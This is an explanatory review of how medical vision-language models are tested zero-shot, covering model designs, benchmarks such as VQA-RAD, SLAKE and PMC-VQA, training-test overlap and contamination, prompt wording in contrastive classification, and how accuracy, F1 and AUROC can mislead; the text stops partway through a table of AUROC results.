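# Zero-shot evaluation of medical vision-language models: protocols, prompt sensitivity and errors in reported accuracy

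## The models, the three tasks and the datasets

A medical vision-language model (VLM) takes a medical image and text as input and produces either text or a score for how well the image and text match. The image may be an X-ray, a CT or MRI scan, a microscope slide, or a photograph of the skin or retina. Developers usually compare these models by zero-shot accuracy, the share of test questions a model answers correctly without worked examples in the prompt and without training on the task (researchers apply the no-training condition unevenly). Accuracy depends both on the model and on how the tester picks the questions, words the prompt, finds the answer in the model's text and decides whether to mark it correct.

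### How a VLM turns an image into an answer

An instruction-tuned VLM has three parts. An image encoder divides the picture into patches and turns them into vectors (lists of numbers). A connector converts these vectors into the form in which the language model represents words. The language model then processes the converted image and the user's question as one sequence and writes a reply. *HuatuoGPT-Vision, Towards Injecting Medical Visual Knowledge into Multimodal LLMs at Scale* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2024) presents a typical example, HuatuoGPT-Vision, which combines a CLIP-family encoder that takes images of 336 by 336 pixels, a connector of two small neural-network layers, and a language model with 34 billion parameters.

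Med-Flamingo uses a different design, taken from the general model Flamingo. The book *Machine Learning for Brain Disorders* (2023) describes its parts. A component called a Perceiver resampler compresses the image features into a fixed number of vectors. Extra layers placed between those of a language model let it use these vectors when it processes text. The language model's own weights stay unchanged.

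In both designs the language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. *PMC-VQA* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) writes the probability of the t-th token of an answer as p(aₜ | I, q, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁), where I is the image, q is the question and a₁ to aₜ₋₁ are the earlier tokens of the answer. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the reference answer. At test time the model gives a probability for every possible next token, and a decoding rule picks one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same input should give the same output each time. Other rules draw a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how likely the less probable tokens are to be drawn. Temperature 0 is equivalent to greedy decoding.

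Instruction tuning trains a model further on pairs of requests and answers so that it follows instructions. Without it, a language model tends to continue the user's text instead of replying to it.

A contrastive model has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained to give matching images and texts similar vectors. Given an X-ray and the phrases "pleural effusion" and "no pleural effusion", it computes which phrase's vector is closer to the image's. It can only rank the texts that the evaluator supplies, whereas an instruction-tuned VLM can write anything, including a paragraph that gives no clear answer. The image encoder inside an instruction-tuned VLM often comes from a contrastive model. For example, Google's MedSigLIP is a contrastive model that people can use alone, and it is also the image encoder in Google's MedGemma.

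### The models that recur

Developers make most medical VLMs by further training a general-purpose VLM, called the base model. A baseline is an earlier model's score that a new result is compared with. A paper's baselines may or may not include the base model's score.

*LLaVA-Med* (2023) introduced the oldest of the models relevant here, an adaptation of the general model LLaVA. A review, *Vision-Language Models for Medical Report Generation and Visual Question Answering* (2024), describes its two training stages. The first trained only the connector, on 600,000 images with captions. The second also trained the language model, on 60,000 images with several rounds of questions and answers. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote those questions and answers using only the text that accompanied the images.

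Med-Flamingo is OpenFlamingo trained further on images and text from medical publications and textbooks. *MMed-RAG* (2024) describes it as a few-shot learner, meaning a model meant to be given a few worked examples before it answers. A zero-shot test therefore uses Med-Flamingo outside its intended setting, which may partly explain any low ranking.

To train HuatuoGPT-Vision, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4V, which accepts images, rewrite the text accompanying 914,960 medical pictures into 1.3 million question-and-answer samples. HuatuoGPT-Vision's language model, Yi-1.5-34B, handles only text, so there is no base VLM in the strict sense. The closest equivalent is a smaller model that they trained with and without the new data.

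*MedGemma Technical Report* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2025) presents a family of models built on Google's Gemma 3, with versions of 4 billion (4B) and 27 billion (27B) parameters. Most image comparisons use the 4B version. The team first trained the image encoder further on more than 33 million medical image-text pairs, about 32.6 million of which used small patches of microscope slides. The successor, MedGemma 1.5 (Sellergren, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report*), keeps the 4B size and adds support for CT and MRI volumes, whole microscope slides, pairs of X-rays from different dates, and locating anatomical structures. The model receives a volume as a series of up to 85 flat slices, each taking up 256 tokens.

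Lingshu, from Alibaba's DAMO Academy, is built on Qwen2.5-VL and comes in 7B and 32B sizes. To train it, Xu, Chan and colleagues (*Lingshu*, 2025) collected 3.75 million existing samples and generated 1.3 million more. They also released MedEvalKit, which runs many models through the same tests. Their results table is one of the few that report results for most of the models discussed here under one procedure.

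Some of the general models in these comparisons have downloadable weights (Gemma 3, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, LLaVA-1.6, InternVL3), while only their owners can run the others (GPT-4.1 and o3 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 and 3 from Google). "General" is a loose term here because, as Xu and colleagues point out, the developers of the InternVL series trained it on a great deal of medical image data.

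### Classification, question answering and report writing

In classification, the model assigns an image to one of a fixed set of categories. For example, the model grades the retinal disease diabetic retinopathy as absent, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative in photographs from the EyePACS dataset. A contrastive model scores how well each of the five labels matches the photograph. For an instruction-tuned VLM, the evaluator rewrites the task as a question with options A to E.

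Visual question answering (VQA) pairs an image with a question about it. A closed-ended question has a fixed set of answers, such as yes/no or options A to D. For example, one question in PMC-VQA asks which imaging technique a picture shows and offers X-ray, magnetic resonance imaging (the correct answer), computed tomography and ultrasound. An open-ended question calls for free text. A model asked where a lesion is may write "the frontal lobe, on the right side" when the reference answer is "right frontal lobe", and someone has to decide whether that counts as correct. An evaluator can make a multiple-choice question open-ended by deleting the options, and Zhang and colleagues run PMC-VQA both ways.

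Captioning requires a short description of an image, and report writing requires the longer text a radiologist would file, usually with a section of findings and a concluding impression. Such output is hard to mark as simply right or wrong because it can be partly correct. In an example from the *MedGemma Technical Report*, the model found the main abnormality on a chest X-ray but understated the signs of cancer. It described a large left pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), a chest tube, and a possible nodule in the right upper lobe. The radiologist had recorded air and some fluid on the left, and multiple nodules in the right lung, "highly suspicious for metastases".

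Classification and VQA overlap considerably. The open-access part of OmniMedVQA consists of about 40 older imaging datasets, most of which supplied plain labels, with a question added to each image. A high score on it is therefore largely a classification result.

### The test sets

Most of the scores come from seven test sets. The table gives the counts from Xu and colleagues, with three additions. The hand-checked test set of PMC-VQA comes from Zhang and colleagues, and the English part of SLAKE and the size of MedXpertQA-MM (the part of MedXpertQA with images) come from the *MedGemma Technical Report*. Chance level is the accuracy expected from random guessing, which is 1/k for a question with k options. For a whole test set, it is the average of 1/k over the questions.

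| Test set | Image source | Question type | Test size | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | MedPix, an online radiology database | 251 closed-ended, 200 open-ended | 451 | 50% on yes/no questions; no fixed level for open-ended ones |
| SLAKE | Three public radiology collections | 836 closed-ended, 1,258 open-ended | 2,094, of which 1,061 in English | As for VQA-RAD |
| PathVQA | Pathology books and a digital library | 3,362 closed-ended, 3,357 open-ended | 6,719 | As for VQA-RAD |
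| PMC-VQA | Figures in PubMed Central papers | Multiple choice, four options | 2,000 checked by hand; 33,430 in version 2 | 25% |
| OmniMedVQA (open-access part) | About 40 older imaging datasets | Multiple choice | 88,996 | Varies with the options: 50% for two, 25% for four |
| MMMU-Medical | College-level material in five health subjects | Mostly multiple choice | 1,927 | 25% on questions with four options |
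| MedXpertQA-MM | Expert-level medical exam questions | Multiple choice, five options | 2,000 | 20% |

A raw percentage means little without the last column. In Xu and colleagues' results, LLaVA-Med scores 20.3% on MedXpertQA, which is what guessing would give, and 30.5% on PMC-VQA, which looks slightly better than guessing. Even that small margin is doubtful, because Zhang and colleagues found that the correct answer in PMC-VQA is B in 30.87% of cases and D in only 15.97%, so a model that always answered B would score about 31%.

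Dataset size also matters. Each question in VQA-RAD is worth 0.22 percentage points of accuracy. SLAKE is larger, with 2,094 questions, but they cover only 180 images, nearly twelve questions per image, so a model that misreads one image can get several questions wrong.

The sets also differ in who wrote the questions. For PMC-VQA, ChatGPT wrote five questions from each figure's caption, with four options each. Zhang and colleagues then used a text-only model to remove questions that needed no image, and a second filter to remove questions that could be answered only from the caption. The second filter was about 82% accurate in their own test, which is partly why they checked a smaller set by hand. They also warn that published figures are easier to interpret than images seen in a clinic, because authors choose them to show typical cases and often add arrows.

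### From a dataset row to a percentage

Suppose a row in a dataset like VQA-RAD contains a chest X-ray, the question "Is there a pneumothorax?", the reference answer "no" and the label "closed-ended". The evaluator makes six choices before this row counts toward a published score.

Evaluators give the model only the questions in the test split, the portion of the dataset set aside for testing. In the original VQA-RAD split, some images appear in both the training and test sets with different questions, so the MedGemma team used its own split. Evaluators also drop whole categories of questions. Chen and colleagues, for example, kept only the closed-ended English questions in SLAKE. The answers to the MMMU test split are not public, so the MedGemma team instead reported results on the validation split, which developers normally use for tuning.

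Xu and colleagues' prompt gives the image first, then the question, then the sentence "Answer the question using a single word or phrase." The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* uses a VQA-RAD prompt that lets the model explain its reasoning first and asks it to end with the words "Final Answer:" and a very short reply. For general models, the report also adds an opening line that describes them as a helpful radiology assistant.

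The evaluator then chooses the decoding settings. The MedGemma team ran each question once per model, using temperature 0 for its own models and the default settings for other companies' models.

Answer parsing means finding a model's final answer in the text it wrote. If the model writes two sentences about clear lungs and ends with "Final Answer: no", the parser only needs to find the fixed phrase and keep what follows. If the model leaves the phrase out, the evaluator needs a fallback, such as searching for "yes" or "no" elsewhere in the text or counting the reply as wrong. When simple matching fails on a multiple-choice question, Xu and colleagues' program computes how similar the reply is to each option and picks the closest.

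The fifth choice is the scoring rule. Exact match gives an answer one point if it is identical to the reference after simple text clean-up, as when both are "no". For open-ended questions, Xu and colleagues use GPT-4.1 as an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether an answer means the same as the reference. The MedGemma reports give VQA-RAD a score for word overlap between the answer and the reference, which measures something different from accuracy, although both run from 0 to 100.

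The last step is averaging. If the model answers 180 of the 251 closed-ended questions correctly, its closed-ended accuracy is 71.7%. The evaluator can publish that figure alone, pool the closed-ended and open-ended questions, or average the two accuracies. Many papers also average across datasets. The final column of Xu and colleagues' table weights all seven test sets equally, so the 451 questions in VQA-RAD count as much as the 88,996 in OmniMedVQA.

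## What counts as zero-shot

Researchers call a test zero-shot under at least four conditions. The weakest is that the prompt contains no worked examples. Another is that the model was not trained on the dataset the questions come from. A stricter condition is that it was not trained on the same task or the same type of image. The last is that the evaluator did not use labelled questions to choose the prompt. A test can meet one of these conditions and fail the rest, so readers need to know what the developers trained the model on as well as what the prompt contained.

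### Hard cases

Google's Med-Gemini, a medical adaptation of Gemini 1.5 Pro, meets only the weakest condition on some of its tests. Yang, Xu, Sellergren and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini*, use zero-shot to mean "no supporting example in prompt". They trained the model on 4,919 English questions from SLAKE's training split and 19,654 from PathVQA's, then tested it on the matching test splits with what they call zero-shot prompt templates. The test questions were new to the model, but it had been trained on thousands of questions produced in the same way, about similar images. It could have learned how SLAKE's answers are usually phrased and which answers are common, but neither would help with a new patient's scan.

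Text-only medical models raise the same problem. The developers of Med42, a family of such models, reported zero-shot results on exam datasets that were also in the training data. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) treats those results as missing. Med-R1, a small medical VLM, is a more extreme case because its developers trained it on the test set of OmniMedVQA. Xu and colleagues call its OmniMedVQA score meaningless and leave it out of their table.

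It is harder to say when a task or image type is new to a model. Yang and colleagues kept the chest X-ray dataset CheXpert out of Med-Gemini's training and count it as out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. But they had trained the model on more than 230,000 chest X-rays from another dataset, MIMIC-CXR, and tested for the same five conditions in both datasets. The dataset was new to the model, but the task and image type were not. The change of dataset still mattered. Med-Gemini beat the general model Gemini Ultra on most labels in MIMIC-CXR, while its results on CheXpert and a third X-ray dataset were mixed.

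Stating exactly what was new to the model, such as the dataset, hospital, disease or imaging technique, is more useful than banning training with the same type of image. A literal ban would exclude almost every medical VLM.

Few evaluations fully meet the condition on prompts. Yang and colleagues compared prompt formats on labelled validation images before choosing one. Jeong and colleagues also chose prompts using validation data, and they concede that this may not be possible in a "truly" zero-shot setting.

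### Lingshu with and without its medical image data

Lingshu also answers without worked examples in the prompt, but in their appendix Xu and colleagues list SLAKE, PathVQA, PMC-VQA and VQA-RAD among its training data. They don't specify which splits they used. They also report removing images and samples that overlap with their test benchmarks, so Lingshu was most likely trained on the training splits and not on the test questions.

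One of their experiments, an ablation (removing one ingredient to measure what changes), gives an idea of how much this matters. They repeated the instruction-tuning stage of the 7B model without its 2.7 million medical image-text samples. The model had still seen about 4.8 million medical captions in earlier stages.

| Test set | Named in Lingshu's training data | Base model (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | Lingshu-7B without medical image-text samples | Lingshu-7B |
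|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE | Yes | 67.2 | 69.0 | 83.1 |
| PathVQA | Yes | 44.1 | 45.2 | 61.9 |
| VQA-RAD | Yes | 64.5 | 66.5 | 67.9 |
| PMC-VQA | Yes | 51.9 | 56.2 | 56.3 |
| OmniMedVQA | No | 63.6 | 78.0 | 82.9 |
| MMMU-Medical | No | 50.6 | 54.1 | 54.0 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | No | 22.3 | 25.6 | 26.7 |

Without these samples, Lingshu loses 14.1 of the 15.9 points it had gained over its base model on SLAKE, and 16.7 of the 17.8 points on PathVQA. The gains may have come from the two datasets' own training splits. The ablation is consistent with this but does not prove it, because it removes all the samples at once, including many other radiology and pathology questions. Xu and colleagues instead attribute the losses to the test sets' concentration on microscope slides and X-rays, which are common in the data they removed.

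The PMC-VQA result doesn't fit the suspicion well, since PMC-VQA was also in the removed data and its score barely changed. One possible reason is that PMC-VQA is multiple-choice, so there is no answer style to learn, unlike with the open-ended questions in SLAKE and PathVQA.

Lingshu still scores 81.6 on SLAKE and 60.1 on PathVQA without the 1.1 million synthetic image samples, and 82.7 and 61.7 without the captions used in instruction tuning. The most likely source of the gains is therefore the question-and-answer datasets that Xu and colleagues collected from others, including SLAKE and PathVQA, unless different parts of the data can substitute for each other. A direct test would remove only the SLAKE and PathVQA training splits, but none of the eight removals in the ablation does this.

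The same training recipe applied to another base model, InternVL3-8B, produced a similar pattern. SLAKE rose from 72.8 to 91.6 and PathVQA from 48.6 to 74.9, while OmniMedVQA rose by only 0.6 points and MMMU-Medical fell by 10.1. The average over the seven test sets rose by 7.2 points, about nine tenths of which came from SLAKE and PathVQA. Someone who saw only the average would conclude that the model had improved on medical images in general.

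HuatuoGPT-Vision provides some evidence on the other side. Chen and colleagues describe training data for it that include no benchmark's training split, and they report tuning on those splits as a separate experiment. When they added their PubMed-based data to the training of an 8B comparison model, its accuracy on SLAKE's closed-ended English questions rose from 59.4% to 74.5%, so a large gain on SLAKE is possible without SLAKE's training split. On PathVQA the gain was 5.8 points, about a third of Lingshu's, although the two teams did not score the same set of questions.

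HuatuoGPT-Vision's evaluation on PMC-VQA is less clearly zero-shot. Its training images and the PMC-VQA images both come from papers in PubMed, so some figures could be in both. Chen and colleagues describe removing training images whose captions were too similar to each other, but this would not detect overlap with PMC-VQA.

Because of these differences, scores listed in the same table may not be comparable. On SLAKE, Xu and colleagues report 67.8% for the 7B version of HuatuoGPT-Vision, 76.4% for MedGemma 4B and 83.1% for Lingshu-7B, but HuatuoGPT-Vision and Lingshu had different exposure to SLAKE. MedGemma can be fairly compared with Lingshu if its developers trained it on SLAKE's training split, and with HuatuoGPT-Vision if they did not.

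A model can also be trained on a test's format without seeing its dataset. Lingshu's listed training data does not include OmniMedVQA, but removing the synthetic samples from training lowered its score on that test from 82.9 to 71.6. To make some of those samples, Xu and colleagues inserted labels from public imaging datasets into 52 question templates and drew the wrong options from the same dataset's other labels. OmniMedVQA was built in much the same way, so Lingshu was trained on the task even if it was not trained on the dataset.

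### The images that VQA-RAD's training and test sets share

VQA-RAD's official release has 1,797 training questions about 313 images and 451 test questions about 203 images. Yang and colleagues compared the image identifiers and found that 202 of the 203 test images are also training images. Some test questions are reworded training questions with the same answer. If a model learns in training that a particular X-ray shows an enlarged heart, a test question about that X-ray partly tests its memory.

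Another split used in earlier research has the same fault. *Does CLIP Benefit Visual Question Answering in the Medical Domain* (2021) reports that every test image in it is also a training image, whereas SLAKE's original split has no images shared between training and test.

The remedy is to split the dataset by image instead of by question. Yang and colleagues did this for all 2,248 question-answer pairs, producing training, validation and test sets of roughly equal size, with 735 questions in the test set. Each VQA-RAD image comes from a different patient, so this also separates the patients. They also balanced open-ended and closed-ended questions across the sets, because open-ended questions are harder and an uneven mix would make the sets differ in difficulty. Jeong and colleagues only deleted training examples that recur in the test set and duplicates within each set. This removes repeated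 questions, but an image can still appear in both the training and test sets with different questions.

Test images can also leak into training data through other datasets. Yang and colleagues dropped 128 of the 12,792 training questions in VQA-Med-2019, a separate set of radiology questions, because it shares some images with VQA-RAD. Lingshu's training data include both datasets. If Xu and colleagues removed every image in VQA-RAD's official test set, only about 111 of VQA-RAD's 313 training images would be left. That may be one reason why Lingshu-7B gained only 3.4 points on VQA-RAD, compared with 15.9 on SLAKE.

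The overlap gives no advantage to a model that never trained on VQA-RAD. The split between training and test sets doesn't matter for such a model, and some evaluators ignore it. *Benchmarking the Thinking Mode of Multimodal Large Language Models in Clinical Tasks* (2025) uses the entire dataset as a test set. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) tests LLaVA-Med on 1,000 training questions, and MedGemma on 808 training and 192 test questions. Ignoring the split provides more questions, which reduces random error, but it is only safe if the developers kept all of VQA-RAD out of training. The resulting scores also can't be compared with scores on the official 451 test questions.

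### Contamination from web pretraining

Developers can remove a benchmark from the data they collect themselves, but they usually can't control what the base model was already trained on. Companies train general models on enormous collections of text and images, much of it from the web, and seldom publish a full list of what they used. This training data may include material from a public benchmark, which researchers call contamination. It may contain the exact question with its answer, the image with its original caption, or many other images from the same source.

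Contamination also complicates comparisons between a medical model and its base model. Jeong and colleagues point out that a general model may already have trained on the medical text that developers later use to adapt it. If so, a small gain from medical training does not mean the text is useless, because the base model may have learned from it already.

Benchmarks made from published material are especially likely to overlap with a model's training data. *An Automated, Contamination-Controlled VQA Benchmark for Evaluating Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives OmniMedVQA and PMC-VQA as examples, and uses private hospital records for its own test to avoid this overlap.

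The benchmark covers 2,509 cases in four groups of cancer patients: liver CT, liver MRI, lung CT and brain MRI. It has 33,870 multiple-choice questions, produced in two ways. In the first, a program fills in a fixed list of findings from each radiology report and turns the entries into questions. The list follows standard reporting systems for each organ, and clinicians reviewed it. In the second, a language model writes questions from the report, and an automatic check discards those whose answer the report does not support. Because the reports are private, no model can have seen the questions in pretraining.

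Liu and colleagues tested five models without worked examples. None accepts a 3D scan in this setup, so the researchers arranged 144 slices from each scan in a 12-by-12 grid and supplied the grid as one image. Each slice was at most about 128 pixels wide. The table gives percent accuracy on the questions written from reports.

| Model | Liver CT | Liver MRI | Lung CT | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
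| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7 | 58.7 | 69.8 | 80.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 44.0 | 38.6 | 63.5 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 44.0 | 27.8 | 56.3 | 67.3 |
| MedGemma 27B | 64.5 | 34.8 | 47.3 | 46.6 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 47.8 | 54.9 | 49.3 | 47.4 |
| Random guessing | 31.6 | 31.9 | 31.2 | 29.7 |

The ranking of the five models depends heavily on the group, so an overall ranking would hide large differences. MedGemma 27B comes first on liver CT and last on brain MRI, where it is 34 points behind Claude Opus 4.6. Its lead on liver CT is small, and the margins of error overlap slightly, but its deficit on brain MRI is far too large to be chance. MedGemma 1.5 has less than a sixth of the parameters but scores 20 points higher than MedGemma 27B on liver MRI. Qwen3-VL does no better than guessing on liver MRI, yet it has the highest accuracy on the fixed-list questions about lung CT.

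These results come from one hospital system, and shrinking the slices probably lowers accuracy on questions about size. Private questions also do not rule out every shortcut, since some models kept most of their accuracy when given a blank image.

Unlike the rest of the data, the brain MRI scans come from a public dataset, though their reports do not. To check whether familiar images affected scores, Liu and colleagues generated questions in the same way for a second, fully private set of brain scans and compared the results. On the fixed-list questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.6% on the public scans and 49.8% on the private ones, and GPT-5.2 scored 65.1% and 46.0%. MedGemma 27B scored about the same on both sets, but its scores were close to chance, so they had little room to fall. On the questions written from reports, none of the three models showed a clear difference.

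The gap of 17 to 19 points could arise because the two general models saw the public scans in pretraining, or because the two groups of patients differ. Liu and colleagues do not claim to know which. They have released the program that generates the questions so that other hospitals can build private tests from their own records, although scores from two such tests would not be directly comparable.

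## Zero-shot classification: how an image is given a label

Evaluators get a label from a VLM in one of two ways. A contrastive model gives each class a score, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. A generative model, such as an instruction-tuned VLM, writes a reply, which the evaluator matches to a class. Scores and replies suit different measures of performance, which makes results for the two kinds of model hard to compare.

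### Scoring an image against a text for each class

With a contrastive model, the evaluator first writes a text for each class. *FOCUS* (Restrepo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark made from ten sets of retinal photographs. Its texts for glaucoma, an eye disease that damages the optic nerve, are "A fundus photograph showing signs of glaucoma" and "A fundus photograph of a healthy eye without glaucoma". The model's two encoders turn the texts and the photograph into vectors, which the program scales to length 1. The dot product of the image vector and a text vector is their cosine similarity, a number between −1 and 1.

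A softmax then turns the similarities into probabilities:

P(disease) = exp(s₁/τ) / (exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₀/τ))

Here s₁ is the image's similarity to the disease text, s₀ is its similarity to the "no disease" text, and τ is the temperature, a small number that magnifies the difference between the two similarities. The formula simplifies to 1/(1 + exp(−(s₁ − s₀)/τ)), so for a given τ the result depends only on the margin s₁ − s₀.

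Suppose the similarities are 0.31 for disease and 0.28 for no disease, and τ is 0.01. The margin is 0.03, which becomes 3 after division by τ, and the probability of disease is about 0.95. If the evaluator rewords the negative text and its similarity rises to 0.32, the margin becomes −0.01 and the probability falls to about 0.27. The label changes from disease to no disease, although the image and the disease text are the same.

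Evaluators set the temperature differently. Restrepo and colleagues multiply all similarities by 100, which is the same as τ = 0.01. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad, 2026), a study of tuberculosis on chest X-rays, keeps the scale that each model learned in training. The formula in *Non-Contrastive Vision-Language Learning with Predictive Embedding Alignment* (2026) has no temperature, so similarities of 0.31 and 0.28 would give the higher-scoring class a probability of only 0.51. The temperature changes the "probability" but not the predicted class or the ranking of images, so the "probability" is a poor guide to how likely the disease is.

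The negative text also varies. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) uses "Chest No Findings" as the negative text for every disease. An X-ray that shows pneumonia but no pneumothorax fits neither text when the model is classifying pneumothorax.

Some evaluators use several texts per class so that their results depend less on one wording. Akhtar and colleagues average the vectors of four texts for their main results. *A Disease-Centric Vision-Language Foundation Model for Precision Oncology in Kidney Cancer* (2025) combines 20 sentence templates with five names for each class to make 100 texts per class, and takes the highest similarity. It also repeatedly draws one text per class at random and reports the mean and 95% interval of the results, which shows how much the wording matters.

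### Asking a generative model for the class

Restrepo and colleagues gave generative models the same photographs, asked whether the eye showed glaucoma or related changes, and instructed them to reply only "yes" or "no". Their program took the first "yes" or "no" in the reply as the label.

A task with more classes needs a list of permitted labels in the prompt. Kukuljan, Dasdelen and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of competence*, gave models such a list for microscope images of single cells, and used GPT-4o to extract the label when a model wrote more than asked. They also tested two contrastive models, BiomedCLIP and the pathology model CONCH, by comparing each image with the class texts.

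A "yes" or "no" can't be used to rank images because it doesn't show how strongly the model favours its answer. Restrepo and colleagues therefore scored each image by the probability that the model gave to "yes" as the first token of its reply. This works only if the reply starts with the answer. Replies from LLaVA-NeXT, one of their six models, often started with a blank space, which makes its score less reliable.

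### Accuracy, balanced accuracy, F1 and AUROC

For a yes/no task, the evaluator counts true positives (TP, diseased images labelled as diseased), false positives (FP), true negatives (TN) and false negatives (FN). Sensitivity is the share of diseased images that the model labels correctly, and specificity is the share of disease-free images that it labels correctly.

| Measure | Definition | Changes with the cut-off | Changes with the share of diseased images |
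|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all images | Yes | Yes |
| Balanced accuracy | (sensitivity + specificity) / 2 | Yes | No |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | Yes | Yes |
| AUROC | Probability that a random diseased image scores higher than a random image without the disease, with ties counting half | No | No |

AUROC stands for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, and many papers shorten it to AUC. Random scores give 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

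An image counts as diseased if its score is above the cut-off. The cut-off is usually a probability of 0.5, which corresponds to a margin of 0. Suppose a new negative text lowers every image's margin by 0.04, as in the example above.

| Image | Margin, old text | Label | Margin, new text | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased A | +0.05 | Disease | +0.01 | Disease |
| Diseased B | +0.03 | Disease | −0.01 | No disease |
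| Diseased C | +0.01 | Disease | −0.03 | No disease |
| Healthy D | +0.02 | Disease | −0.02 | No disease |
| Healthy E | −0.01 | No disease | −0.05 | No disease |
| Healthy F | −0.02 | No disease | −0.06 | No disease |

Accuracy falls from 83% to 67%, and F1 from 86% to 50%. AUROC stays at 0.89 because eight of the nine pairs of a diseased and a healthy image are in the right order with either text (the exception is C and D). Adding a constant to every margin doesn't change the order of the images, but it can move images across a fixed cut-off. Moving the cut-off to −0.04 would restore the old accuracy, but finding that value requires labelled images, which a strict zero-shot test does not allow.

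Accuracy and AUROC can therefore disagree. Restrepo and colleagues averaged the results of contrastive models made for eye images. For glaucoma, accuracy was 75.7% but AUROC was 0.541, barely better than chance. Judging by another measure in the same results, about 23% of the images were positive for glaucoma, so answering "no" every time would be about 77% accurate. For referable diabetic retinopathy (disease serious enough to send the patient to a specialist), AUROC was higher, at 0.672, but accuracy was only 44.0%.

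### When the label hardly depends on the image

Prediction collapse means giving the same answer whatever the image shows. On a balanced test set of n diseased and n healthy images, a model that always answers "yes" has n true positives and n false positives, so its accuracy is n/2n = 50% and its F1 is 2n/(2n + n) = 67%. A model that always answers "no" has no true positives and n false negatives, so its accuracy is also 50% but its F1 is 0. Balanced accuracy is 50% for both. If a table reports F1 without accuracy, readers may mistake the 67% for reasonable performance.

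If the share of diseased images is p, always answering "yes" gives an accuracy of p and an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), and always answering "no" gives an accuracy of 1 − p.

Wang, Liu and Arcucci (2024), in *How Does Diverse Interpretability of Textual Prompts Impact Medical Vision-Language Zero-Shot Tasks?*, report a result that matches the first pattern. They tested an older model, MedKLIP, on 8,482 chest X-rays, half of them positive for COVID-19. Given a description written in the style of a radiologist, the model had an accuracy of 50.2% and an F1 of 66.7%, so it must have labelled almost every image as COVID-19. Its AUROC was 0.600, so the scores contained a little information, but the cut-off was too low to use it. Choosing the cut-off that maximises F1 can produce this result with any weak model, because labelling every image as positive already gives an F1 of 67% on this dataset.

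Giving the same answer for every image can easily score higher than a real model on an unbalanced test set. Fabijan, Kolejwa and colleagues (*Assessing the Diagnostic Accuracy of BiomedCLIP for Detecting Contrast Use*, 2026) tested BiomedCLIP on 143 oesophageal X-rays of children, with one pair of texts per question.

| Question | Images where the answer is yes | BiomedCLIP's accuracy | Accuracy of the best constant answer |
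|---|---|---|---|
| Is the whole oesophagus visible? | 0 | 100% | 100% ("no") |
| Is there contrast agent (a liquid that shows up on X-rays)? | 128 | 67.8% | 89.5% ("yes") |
| Is there a stricture (a narrowing)? | 29 | 24% | 79.7% ("no") |

The perfect score on the first question is meaningless. The experts answered "yes" only if a single image showed the entire oesophagus, which none did, but BiomedCLIP was given only the text "This is an image of the esophagus".

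Fabijan and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.854 for contrast agent and describe the model's ability to tell the images apart as good. This figure is incompatible with their other results. BiomedCLIP correctly identified about 73% of the images with contrast agent but wrongly flagged 12 of the 15 without it. Those 12 images scored higher than every positive image the model missed, so each can have scored below at most 73% of the positives. Even if the other three scored below every positive, the AUROC could be no higher than 0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 1, or about 0.79. The balanced accuracy is 47%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

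For strictures, the AUROC was 0.26, so images with a stricture tended to score lower than images without one. Fabijan and colleagues checked for swapped labels and found none. They suspect that the model responded to the bright contrast agent instead of the narrowing, but they did not test this. Reversing the scores would give an AUROC of 0.74. However, Akhtar and colleagues, discussing similar results of their own, point out that reversing scores after seeing the results creates a new, unvalidated classifier.

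When there are many classes, a model can assign most images to only a few of them. Kukuljan and colleagues tested models on 549 images of blood cells in 11 classes of roughly equal size. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Llama 3.2 put most cells into two classes, lymphocytes and segmented neutrophils. LLaVA-Med and CONCH also used mainly two classes each. Gemini 2.0 had the highest weighted F1 (the average of the F1 scores of all classes, weighted by class size), at 0.24, compared with 0.09 for random guessing. CONCH scored 0.03 and LLaVA-Med 0.02.

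CONCH and LLaVA-Med may have recognised cells no worse than random guessing would. A model that picked at random between two of the 11 labels would be right 9% of the time, the same as one that picked among all 11. But its weighted F1 would be only 0.03, because the nine labels it never used would each have an F1 of 0.

Kukuljan and colleagues suggest that the models default to the most common cells, since lymphocytes and segmented neutrophils make up over 75% of white blood cells. This may be true of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Llama 3.2, but it does not explain why LLaVA-Med favoured band neutrophils or CONCH favoured myelocytes, both immature cells that are uncommon in healthy blood. Although the study came out in July 2026, the general models it tested are far older than the best ones now available, so its scores are mainly of historical interest.

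### When rewording changes the ranking

If rewording changes the two text vectors by d₁ and d₀, the margin of an image with vector v changes by v · (d₁ − d₀). This change usually differs between images, so rewording can affect AUROC as well as accuracy.

Restrepo and colleagues measured this by testing six contrastive models with their original texts and three alternatives. For glaucoma, the alternatives would be "Glaucoma" (label only), "A retina with glaucoma" (with/without) and "A retinal image showing signs of glaucoma" (finding statement), each with a matching negative. The table shows AUROC, averaged over all datasets and diseases.

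| Model | Trained mainly on | Original | Label only | With/without | Finding statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAIR | Eye images | 0.720 | 0.696 | 0.798 | 0.822 |
| RET-CLIP | Eye images | 0.689 | 0.618 | 0.604 | 0.572 |
| MedSigLIP | Medical images | 0.582 | 0.466 | 0.373 | 0.406 |
| SigLIP2 | General images | 0.547 | 0.519 | 0.494 | 0.548 |
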